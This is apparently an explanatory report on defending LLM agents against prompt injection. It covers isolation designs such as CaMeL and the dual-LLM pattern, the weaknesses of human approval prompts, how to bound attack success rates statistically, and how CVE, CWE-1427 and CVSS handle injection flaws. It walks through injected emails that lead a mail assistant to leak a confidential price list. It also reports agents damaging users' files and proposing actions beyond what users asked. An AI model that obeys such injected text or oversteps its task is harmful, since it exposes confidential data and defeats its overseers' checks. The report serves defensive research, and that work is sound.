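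Under this rule, the order of steps matters. To answer the supplier, the assistant needs both the supplier's email and the delivery schedule. If it reads the email first, it loses permission to search for the schedule. If it finds the schedule first, that document is already in the input when the outsider's text arrives, and an injected instruction could leak it through a route like the one in EchoLeak, so the application must also close such routes. In either case, a strict version of the rule lets the assistant draft the reply but requires the employee to send it.

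A developer can avoid some of this by giving the email to a separate copy of the model. Then only the copy loses its privileges, as long as the main model doesn't read the copy's output.

### Fixed plans and isolated readers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read such text, it should be impossible for the text to trigger a harmful action. Each design gives up some flexibility because the researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

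| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content that a planned call sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
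| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Make the reading model return a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then calls tools and reading models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

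Plan-then-execute is the easiest to apply to the mail assistant. In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and the application accepts no others. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the message, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a request to approve a payment.

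The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the two jobs more strictly by giving reading and planning to different models. Suppose the assistant has to send a message to an address found in an email. The reading model extracts the address, and ordinary code stores it under a name such as `ADDRESS_1`. The planning model receives only this name and uses it to call the mail tool. The code inserts the real address when the tool runs. An instruction hidden in the email therefore never reaches the planning model, although the extracted address may still be the attacker's.

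Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an email assistant would lose little with these designs, because outside text should seldom determine which actions it takes. But an assistant that follows a fixed plan exactly can still leak data, as one of their own sample requests shows. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, and the plan is to read the email, search the mailbox, write an answer and send it. What the assistant searches for depends on the email, so a hostile sender can get it to look for something confidential and include it in the reply. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can influence the inputs to planned actions in this way.

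### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, addresses this weakness by also tracking the data. It uses the code-then-execute design and works in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. Where the program needs something from an email, a reading model without tools extracts it. The planning model never sees the result.
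4. The interpreter records the sources of every value and updates the record when the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a set of security policies and blocks the call if it would break one.

For the supplier's question, the planning model might write this simplified program:

```
mail  = read_mail(sender="orders@supplier.example")
order = reader("Which order number is this about?", mail)
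date  = look_up_delivery(order)
send_mail(to="orders@supplier.example", body=date)
```

The control flow, which is the choice and order of the steps, comes from the employee's request. The data flow is the movement of values between steps, and some of those values come from the supplier. If a hidden line gets the reading model to return "price list" instead of an order number, the lookup finds no such order. If the planning model had instead written a search of all company documents, that search might have found the price list. A policy that allows only staff to receive the price list would then block the last step.

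This is the closest equivalent of a parameterised query for an assistant, because the program is complete before the stranger's text has any effect. However, a value in the shop's database query can only match a product name or not, whereas the supplier's email can determine which order the program looks up and, in a more open-ended task, shape the whole message. The protection therefore depends on the policies as well as the separation.

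Influence can also spread without any text being copied. Suppose the program sends an alert only if an email is urgent. The alert may contain nothing from the email, but the email's sender decided whether it went out. CaMeL has a strict setting that tracks this influence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that planted false data succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against the normal setting and never against the strict one. The paper also warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real applications.

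The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in a tradition of information-flow control that goes back to 1976. SP 800-53 includes the same idea as control AC-4. CaMeL adds a way for ordinary code to see the flows, because they pass through a program instead of mixing inside one model.

### What the protection costs

Researchers commonly test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel booking, cloud storage and the workplace chat service Slack. Each attack pairs a user task with an injected one. The benchmark measures how many user tasks the agent completes and how many injected tasks it resists.

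*Language-Based Agent Control* compares CaMeL with ELBA on the Slack part of a benchmark, which has 21 user tasks and five injected tasks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies switched on in both systems, and about 15 per cent more without policies. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any data, whereas ELBA can read something, decide what to do next and lose only the privileges that no longer fit. The comparison doesn't give a general ranking, because ELBA's developers ran it and Slack is one of several settings in the benchmark.

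The security results were less informative because all four models resisted all 105 combinations of user task and injection, even without policies. The standard attacks on AgentDojo have become too easy for current models, so testing with them mostly shows the drawbacks of a protective design. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a reading agent's task with the attacker's instructions whenever the agent received injected text. They then ran ELBA 735 times with each model, with and without the rule that lowers privileges.

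| Model | Injections resisted without policies | Injections resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 100% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84% | 100% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 100% | 67% | 40% |

The policies stopped every attack even though the researchers had forced the model to obey the attacker. No filter or training method in the earlier comparisons could do this. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and 44 per cent. Stopping every attack means only that no injection achieved a goal the policies forbade. Without a policy on delivery addresses, for example, the system could still have sent goods to a thief.

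Better policies might recover some of the lost tasks, but the design excludes others because the user wants outside text to determine the action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions from a database. An unrestricted agent can read the first results and write another query if something is missing. Under a fixed plan it can't, because the model never sees the results. The same problem arises when a programming agent has to choose its next step based on an error message, or when an employee asks a mail assistant to follow the steps in a message from the IT department.

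Labels cause a further problem in long sessions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the application has to assume that everything a model reads influences everything it writes afterward, because nobody can trace the effect of one sentence through the model. Once an assistant reads a newsletter, all its later answers count as influenced by it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that tracking also slows agents down, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when it's safe. Ordinary code can remove the label from an order number after confirming that the value is a number, since digits alone can't carry an instruction. Code can't check a paragraph this way, so many systems refer such cases to a person.

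### Human approval

Employee approval fills a gap in the permission checks because the employee knows what they asked for. If the assistant asks, "Send the price list to this outside address?", an employee who only wanted a summary should say no. This depends on the employee reading the question and being able to judge the answer, and both become less likely as the number of questions grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue: people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

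Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

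An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that classifier the default, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, people who use these agents on their own files behave in much the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

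Most users of a mail assistant aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day with an assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40.3 per cent of the time. The rate falls to about 32 per cent if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and few people would mind.

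Yan's participants were much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and dangers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the plain wording helped. No attacker was trying to mislead Yan's participants.

Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This should have reduced the number of decisions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they did worse than the people who had no rules. The study is small, has a single author and took participants about 11 minutes, but it gives companies reason to doubt that letting staff write their own permissions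 will solve the problem.

Better wording has limits too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, so they could clearly be improved. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the assistant asks whether to send an order confirmation to the supplier's new address, the employee sees a plausible recipient and document, but whether the address is genuine depends on who wrote the email that supplied it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar difficulty among 36 people supervising a programming agent, who were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible error.

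The flow records in systems such as CaMeL could supply the missing information. The prompt would show that the address came from an outside email and appears nowhere in the company's records. The application can also use the flow records to carry out actions that satisfy the policies and ask only about the rest. For example, the assistant would send a delivery date to the supplier's usual address without asking, but ask before sending a document to a new one. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites work that uses fixed rules in this way. Employees are more likely to read these prompts if they see two a week instead of fifty a day.

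People also seem more willing to object to a whole plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many probably rejected a plan because they disliked the solution, not because of security, but they had at least read it. With the mail assistant, the employee could approve the short program before any outside text could influence it.

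Replacing the employee with a classifier avoids fatigue, but the classifier has the same weakness as other filters. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and after improvements it still missed 7 per cent of deliberately constructed attacks in a separate test by Apollo Research. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. A company that relies on such reviews can measure how well they work as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing staff a harmless test prompt that they should refuse and recording how many refuse it.

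## Testing, vulnerability records and patches for a model that varies

A company that shows its staff test prompts learns what share of dangerous actions they refuse. Tests of a model's resistance to attack similarly measure the share of attacks it resists. But verification standards such as OWASP's ASVS use pass-or-fail requirements, and the systems for recording and repairing flaws are designed for flaws that are either present or absent.

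### Requirements that still pass or fail

To check ASVS requirement 1.2.5, on operating-system commands, a tester reads the code that builds the command and submits a value with a second command inside it. The program passes if the second command doesn't run. Another tester who repeats the check on the same version will get the same result, so a buyer can rely on the report without repeating the test.

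Many requirements for the mail assistant keep this form. To check that the application logs the model's input, a tester sends the employee an email containing a made-up word, requests a summary and searches the log for the word. Other checks seem to depend on the model, but the tester can replace it with a stub, a few lines of code that return a reply the tester chooses. If the stub returns a tool call that sends the price list to an outside address, the tester can see whether the surrounding code blocks it. The result is repeatable, and it holds even for a model that obeys the attacker completely.

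| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains the model's full input | Search it for a made-up word from a test email | Pass or fail |
| The application encodes replies before a browser displays them | Have a stub return a script | Pass or fail |
| The mail tool refuses addresses outside an approved list | Have a stub call it with another address | Pass or fail |
| The system prompt contains no passwords | Read it | Pass or fail |
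| The model ignores instructions in emails | Send emails with hidden instructions | A rate |
| The model keeps its system prompt secret | Ask for it in many different ways | A rate |
| The output classifier catches harmful replies | Run it on labelled examples | Two rates, for misses and false alarms |

The model may ignore the hidden line in an email in one run and follow it in the next. A developer can remove most of this variation by having the software always pick the most likely token, but the result then repeats only for that exact email, so an email with even one word changed has to be tested separately.

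For this reason, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate applies only to the test session that produced it, and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. It suggests a series of runs to get a rough benchmark. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the weakness register's entry for prompt injection, also advises testers to run each test case several times to make sure that the bad behaviour isn't possible. It doesn't specify how many times, and no number of runs could prove that the behaviour is impossible.

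### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions and the model follows none of them. Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, that is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would get through the whole test about one time in 20. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run has a 5 per cent chance:

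(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, 100,000 emails of the same kind would cause about 1,000 failures. A tester can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials, if none of them failed.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 requests |
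|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. A rule that allowed no failures would reject many good models by chance, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials.

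The trials also have to be independent, and in real test sets they often aren't. Suppose the tester has only ten attack techniques and writes 30 versions of each. If the versions of a technique tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials with no successful attack give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of techniques that work. Readers can't see this problem if the report gives only the total of 300.

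### An attacker who chooses the inputs

Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies only to the average failure rate over the collection of emails the tester sampled from. An attacker has no reason to choose emails at random and needs only one that works.

For example, there might be 100,000 ways to word the request for the price list, of which ten always work on this model and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then 0.01 per cent. A tester who picks 300 wordings at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding none of the ten, and would then correctly report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. An attacker who finds one of the ten succeeds every time. If p(x) is the chance that email x works, the tester estimates the mean of p(x), while the attacker looks for its maximum. More random trials improve the estimate of the mean but do little to find the maximum.

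Nor does an attacker have to search at random, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed.

Random testing of ordinary software can miss a dangerous input in the same way. A tester might try 300 product names in the shop's search field and never type a quotation mark. But that tester can read the code, see a parameterised query and conclude that no search term will run as a command. Nobody can yet rule out every dangerous email in this way by reading a model's weights.

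### What a standard could require instead

A requirement that the model "resists prompt injection" is impossible to verify because it doesn't limit what the attacker may try. A standard can set those limits and ask for a red-team test, in which people or programs play the attacker. For the mail assistant, the requirement might look like this, with the numbers only as illustrations:

| Part of the requirement | Example |
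|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can email employees, knows which model and filters the company uses, and can practise on a copy of the assistant |
| Attempt budget | 500 practice attempts for each goal, then ten emails to the assistant under test |
| Success criterion | A marked copy of the price list arrives at an outside test address |
| Retest interval | Every three months, and before any change to the model, system prompt, tools or filters goes live |

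The standard can then set a limit, so the test again ends in a pass or a fail. If the red team pursues 50 separate goals and achieves none, the upper bound on the share of such goals it could achieve is about 6 per cent. That bound applies only to this attacker with this budget, and the certificate should include that qualification.

Testers need to choose the success criterion carefully. If they count a success whenever the model writes that it will send the price list, they will include some cases in which it never sends it. If a second model judges the results, its mistakes affect the success rate. Ordinary code can check whether a marked file has reached a test address, so two testers will agree on the count.

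The attacks must also fit the application. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, where attacks unrelated to banking can produce a misleading attack success rate. They propose separate scores for attacks inside and outside the application's subject, and warn against comparing different applications by attack success rate alone.

A company could still pass by hiring a weak red team. One safeguard is to have the same team attack a version of the assistant without its defences. If the team can't break that version, its failure to break the protected one is little evidence that the defences work. The standard should also set a minimum capability and budget for the attacker, because a company could otherwise choose an attacker who sends only one email.

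Srivastava and colleagues note that manual red teaming is slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, which is a good argument for automating routine retests. But the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition outperformed the automated search, so a standard that accepted only automated attacks would be too easy to pass.

### One flaw or a thousand

A red team that finds one email that works may find a thousand rewordings that work too. A tester who finds SQL injection doesn't report every string that triggers it, because one change to the code stops them all. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) use much the same test. Organisations that assign CVE numbers, many of them software suppliers, should give separate numbers to flaws that are "independently fixable" and a single number when they are unsure. The thousand rewordings therefore count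 as one vulnerability if a single change stops them, such as disconnecting the mail tool whenever the assistant reads outside mail.

This test is harder to apply to filters and training. A deny-list blocks each phrase separately, so on a literal reading each phrase is independently fixable and could have its own number. Training makes all thousand phrases less likely to work without necessarily stopping any of them. When a repair is incomplete, the rules let the assigning organisation either treat the remaining attacks as a new vulnerability or keep the old number, so two suppliers could count the same attacks differently.

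The count also depends on where the flaw lies, because only products that share the vulnerable code should share a number. If the flaw is in the model, every assistant built on it might share one number, but if it is in how each company connected its tools, each product would need its own. An assistant that the company built only for its own staff would normally get no number, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

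Getting past a detector usually doesn't count as a vulnerability either, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. An injection filter that misses a malicious email is therefore not normally considered vulnerable. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the CVE Program's working group on AI initially made a similar distinction. Prompt injection that only evades detection would generally not receive a CVE number, but injection that produces a familiar weakness, such as exposure of personal data, could. The price-list attack could therefore receive a number, because the company loses confidential data.

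### What CWE-1427 covers

A CVE record usually names the type of weakness behind the flaw. One such type, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE added the entry in November 2024 and placed it under command injection (CWE-77).

The description seems to fit the email with the white text. But MITRE says in its notes for analysts that a different entry might be needed when the prompt contains third-party text that the product shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection, or when the main problem is a jailbreak. It doesn't name the alternatives there. One analyst could record the price-list attack under CWE-1427 and another under the entry for confused deputies, and both could defend their choice.

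The entry's advice on repairs is uneven. In one example, a program asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds an instruction to write a pirate-style poem about a parrot. MITRE's solution is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which leaves no room for an instruction. In another example, the system prompt contains a secret token, and the first repair is to tell the model to refuse requests for it. MITRE says this significantly reduces the risk. It may do so for the sample attack, but measuring the reduction would require repeated tests. MITRE then suggests a much better repair, redesigning the program so that the secret isn't in the prompt.

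MITRE also rates sanitising user input as highly effective, although the same entry says that a model often cannot recognise malicious instructions. The rating makes sense when the input is a CWE number, but not when it is an email. An assessor who relied on it could give a mail assistant credit for a control that gives it little protection.

In August 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed 19 vulnerabilities under the entry for prompt injection. This small number doesn't measure how common prompt injection is. Some flaws begin with prompt injection and end with the attacker's code running, and an analyst who records only the last step will file them under code injection. Other prompt injection flaws are in products that have no CVE records.

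### When the application gets a CVE and when the model does

Prompt injection fits the CVE system best when an application has a specific flaw that its supplier can fix. For example, an attacker could use prompt injection in GitLab, a code-hosting product, to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may read. The record for this flaw, CVE-2024-3303, as reproduced by GCVE, lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed it (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so a customer can check its own installation against them. A newer record, CVE-2026-18733, concerns a set of agent tools from Amazon. In versions before 0.8.0, injected text could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs a command.

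NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should nearly always be assigned to the framework or application that uses a model, rather than to the model itself. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is no for most attacks. In its view, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is calculating its output as usual, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the prompt without enough protection. NVIDIA compares the model to a database on which a website carelessly lets strangers run SQL, where the fault lies with the website.

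NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for models whose training data someone has poisoned so that a certain trigger causes bad behaviour. The resulting weight file has a defect that other models don't share, so a CVE could identify which file to delete, though the company thinks supply-chain checks would often work better.

The comparison with a database is only partly convincing. A website's developer can remove the danger with a parameterised query, but the developer of a mail assistant has no equally complete repair for a model that follows strangers' instructions. Models also differ in how often attacks succeed, from about 2 to 94 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Buyers would benefit from knowing a model's rate, but a CVE would be a poor way to publish it because the rate resembles a crash-test rating more than a record of a single defect. NVIDIA also has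 an interest in keeping CVEs away from models because it distributes them, although its proposal would assign many CVEs to frameworks, which it also supplies.

Similarly, OpenAI's (2025) policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, which researchers should report through a separate safety channel. OpenAI also generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software that it distributes, not to those on its own servers. A company that rents a model may therefore have no public record to consult when the provider discovers or repairs a weakness in it. Microsoft, by contrast, assigned a number to EchoLeak, which it repaired on its own servers.

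If a supplier declines to treat an already public flaw as a vulnerability, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the CVE rules require an organisation higher up in the programme to decide whether it is one. The rules also forbid anyone to base that decision solely on the type of technology, and they give cloud services and AI as examples. A jailbreak still counts as a vulnerability only if someone shows that it affects security.

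The register's maintainers have been working on clearer advice for some time. In 2023, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP's LLM project said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* that the CVE system would have to evolve to cover attacks in natural language. His colleague Steve Wilson pointed out that LLM applications also contain conventional flaws that CVE and CVSS can already handle. In December 2024, a CVE board member urged the others to define limits for AI vulnerabilities before outside organisations did (CVE Program, 2024).

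By October 2025, the working group on AI had drafted a playbook for suppliers of products with AI features. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. At a public forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) turned to a more urgent problem, the growing number of reports produced by AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and flaws the tools had invented. Those complaints are about AI tools that find flaws, but separate reports for a thousand rewordings of one prompt injection would add to the same queue of reports.

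### Scoring an attack that works only sometimes

CVSS has no place to enter a success rate. Its attack complexity metric covers security measures an attacker has to get around. According to the version 4.0 wording reproduced in docs.rs' *attack_complexity.rs*, the metric excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. The security firm Assured explains that version 4.0 has a separate metric, attack requirements, for conditions that aren't security measures. One example is a race condition, a flaw that can be exploited only if two events happen in the right order, so an attacker may have to try repeatedly.

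A race condition is the closest conventional parallel to a prompt injection that works one time in 50. Checkmarx, a security vendor, gives a score of 9.2 to a race condition that could let an outsider take full control of a server. It marks attack requirements as present because the attacker has to win the race. Without the race, the same flaw would score 9.3, so uncertainty about whether an attempt will work lowers the score by 0.1 points.

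This makes sense if the attack is easy to repeat, because the attacker will eventually succeed. The CVSS SIG maintains the scoring system, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a measure of worst-case severity, independent of where a product is installed. The group strongly recommends that companies adjust the score for current threats and their own set-up. For example, a company whose assistant can't send mail could reduce the score for the price-list attack. But these adjustments don't record a success rate either. An assistant that follows 90 per cent of injected instructions can have the same score as one that follows 2 per cent, and training that reduces the rate from 90 to 2 per cent may leave the score unchanged.

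In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well existing scoring systems distinguish attacks on LLMs. They combined three LLMs' assessments of 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and the copying of models, using CVSS and three other systems. The scores barely varied between types of attack. This is consistent with how CVSS works, but it may also partly reflect how the three LLMs assign ratings. Security analysts working from the same descriptions might have separated the attacks more clearly.

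OWASP has proposed its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent, along with a threat multiplier and a factor for existing protections. According to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the ten factors include how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use and whether the flaw could spread to other agents. For the mail assistant, AIVSS could give the same injected instruction a higher score when the model can send mail than when it can only write summaries.

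Non-determinism is also one of the factors, but it covers whether a flaw appears inconsistently and is therefore harder to detect, not how often an attack succeeds. An attack that works one time in 100 could get a higher score because testers miss it, even though each attempt is less likely to do damage. Combining these two effects in one number hides both. The scoring document also includes a warning that adding or multiplying its ratings can suggest more precision than they have, because levels such as low, medium and high have an order but no fixed distance between them.

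Huang (2026) announced the current draft in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it went out for community review. Until such a system is established, a supplier could publish a CVSS score alongside the measured success rate, the model version and the number of attempts. Security teams would then know how severe a successful attack would be and how much effort it would take.

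### Patching code and updating a model

A patch to ordinary code can remove a flaw, while a model update usually makes an attack less likely to work. The repairs differ at almost every step:

| Step | SQL injection in the shop | Prompt injection in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the attack | One search term works every time | Repeat the email to estimate how often it works |
| Find the cause | A line that pastes text into a command | No single line or weight is responsible |
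| Make the change | Use a parameterised query | Train the model on more attacks or add a filter |
| Check the repair | No search term can run as a command | The tested emails work less often, but others may still work |
| Look for side effects | Read the changed lines and run the existing tests | Test ordinary tasks again, since any reply may have changed |
| Distribute it | Release a numbered version for shops to install | Replace the model on the provider's servers or offer a new version |
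| Confirm it | Read the installed version number | Measure the rate again in the finished application |

A repair can appear to work by chance. Suppose an attack succeeded three times in 300 trials before the update and never in 300 trials afterwards. A model whose failure rate had stayed at 1 per cent would produce the same clean result about one time in 20, so the developer needs more trials. The developer also needs to test new attacks, because a model trained on the original emails may have learned to resist only those.

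A patch can have side effects on tasks unrelated to the attack. Suppose an update trains an email assistant to resist instructions in the emails it summarises. A supplier writes, "Please use the rear entrance for deliveries this week." Before the update, the assistant includes this in its summary. Afterwards, it might leave the sentence out, and the driver goes to the wrong entrance. No security test would catch this omission. A stricter filter causes a similar problem when it withholds the supplier's email altogether.

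Code patches can also be incomplete. The first fix for the Log4j flaw left some configurations open to attack, and the remaining problem received its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. But developers could identify the code responsible and fix it in a later release, whereas with a model they may know only that some attacks still work.

For that reason, the company should first look for a repair outside the model. If the company blocks the application from sending mail after reading an outside message, the price list can't leave by that route, whatever the model does. A tester can confirm this with a stub, and the result won't change when the provider updates the model. Retraining is still useful when the assistant has to act on outside text.

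### How long a certificate stays valid

Conventional software that a company installs stays the same until someone updates it, but a model that the company rents from a provider can change without any change to the company's own code. Many providers offer a general model name that points to the newest version, and dated versions that stay fixed. The company should use a dated version and record it in the test report. This only partly solves the problem, because providers retire old versions and may change the filters around a model without changing its name.

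MITRE recommends new tests whenever a developer adopts another model or someone updates a model's weights. Srivastava and colleagues also argue that red teaming must be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes. Developers should also retest the mail assistant after adding a tool or rewriting the system prompt, since either change can turn a harmless response into a damaging action.

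A small daily test can give warning of unannounced changes. Suppose the assistant normally fails in 1 per cent of a fixed set of 300 trials, and the company sets an alarm for seven or more failures. If the rate is still 1 per cent, there will be a false alarm on about 3 per cent of days. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the test will catch it on about 80 per cent of days, so the company would probably notice within a day or two. An alarm can prompt the company to run the full red-team test early, though the daily test can't find new kinds of attack.

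A test result can also go out of date without any change to the application, because attackers find new techniques. Under the CVE rules, an encryption algorithm that was once secure can become a vulnerability when computers get faster. Similarly, a mail assistant that passed its tests can become vulnerable as soon as someone publishes a new injection technique.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally runs for three years, with yearly audits in between. That period suits a finding that the company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but it is far too long for a measured injection rate, because the provider may withdraw the tested model after six months. A certificate for an LLM application could keep the usual period for checks such as logging and output encoding, and set a much earlier expiry date for the red-team results. Those results should also lapse as soon as the company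 changes anything they depend on. The company therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to announce model changes early enough for the company to repeat the tests.

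## How three standards have been adapted for AI

NIST, ETSI and OWASP have each adapted conventional security to AI differently. NIST adjusts controls in its existing catalogue. ETSI, a European standards body, has written a new baseline. OWASP has kept the form of its web standard but written new requirements for it. None of their documents can rely on the five assumptions about software that are less reliable for LLMs, such as the assumption that a program can tell commands from data.

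### NIST adjusts its catalogue

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on, and many organisations already have procedures for planning and assessing SP 800-53 controls. NIST therefore plans to reuse these controls through a series of overlays, which adjust them for different kinds of AI.

The first examples are in an outline that NIST (2026) circulated for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, and describes three steps for building an overlay:

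1. Match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI with SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit them.
2. Identify the controls the organisation should already have because they belong to the baseline for moderate-impact systems, where a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm.
3. Adjust the selected controls to the use case.

The second step saves work but makes the overlay depend on the baseline. An overlay may include an extension of a control but omit the control itself, on the assumption that the organisation's ordinary IT already has it. A start-up that never applied the baseline would have gaps the overlay doesn't address. NIST has asked reviewers whether the assumption is right and intends to revisit it.

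In the third step, NIST can suggest values for a control's blanks, reword the requirement, expand the explanation, or add related controls and references. Its adjustment of AC-6, on least privilege, changes only the explanation:

| Part of the control | Treatment in the outline |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No change |
| Blanks for the organisation to fill in | No change |
| Explanation | Least privilege applies to models, pipelines and AI agents as well as people; organisations should consider separate identities for training, serving and monitoring software |
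| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Related attacks | Two entries in NIST's taxonomy |

This advice would also help with the mail assistant. The company would give the assistant its own account, with access only to the mailboxes and folders it needs. But because the assistant's job includes both searching documents and sending mail, it would still have the permissions to send out the price list. The explanation describes permissions changing over a system's life, but the assistant's would have to change with each request.

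NIST's outline adds a new explanation to eleven controls. It also suggests a value for a blank in one of them, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. The suggestion is to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. None of the eleven requirements changes, and five of the controls are already in the moderate baseline, so an assessor who checks only the requirement would check the same thing as before. The examples are illustrative, so the finished overlay may go further.

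NIST's outline explains SI-3(8), a control on detecting unauthorised commands, in a way that may not work for LLMs. It recommends parsing incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. This is reasonable for one of the outline's two scenarios, a model that predicts machine failures from sensor data, because a temperature reading should never contain a command. But an instruction in an email is written in ordinary prose, which has no distinctive syntax for a parser to detect.

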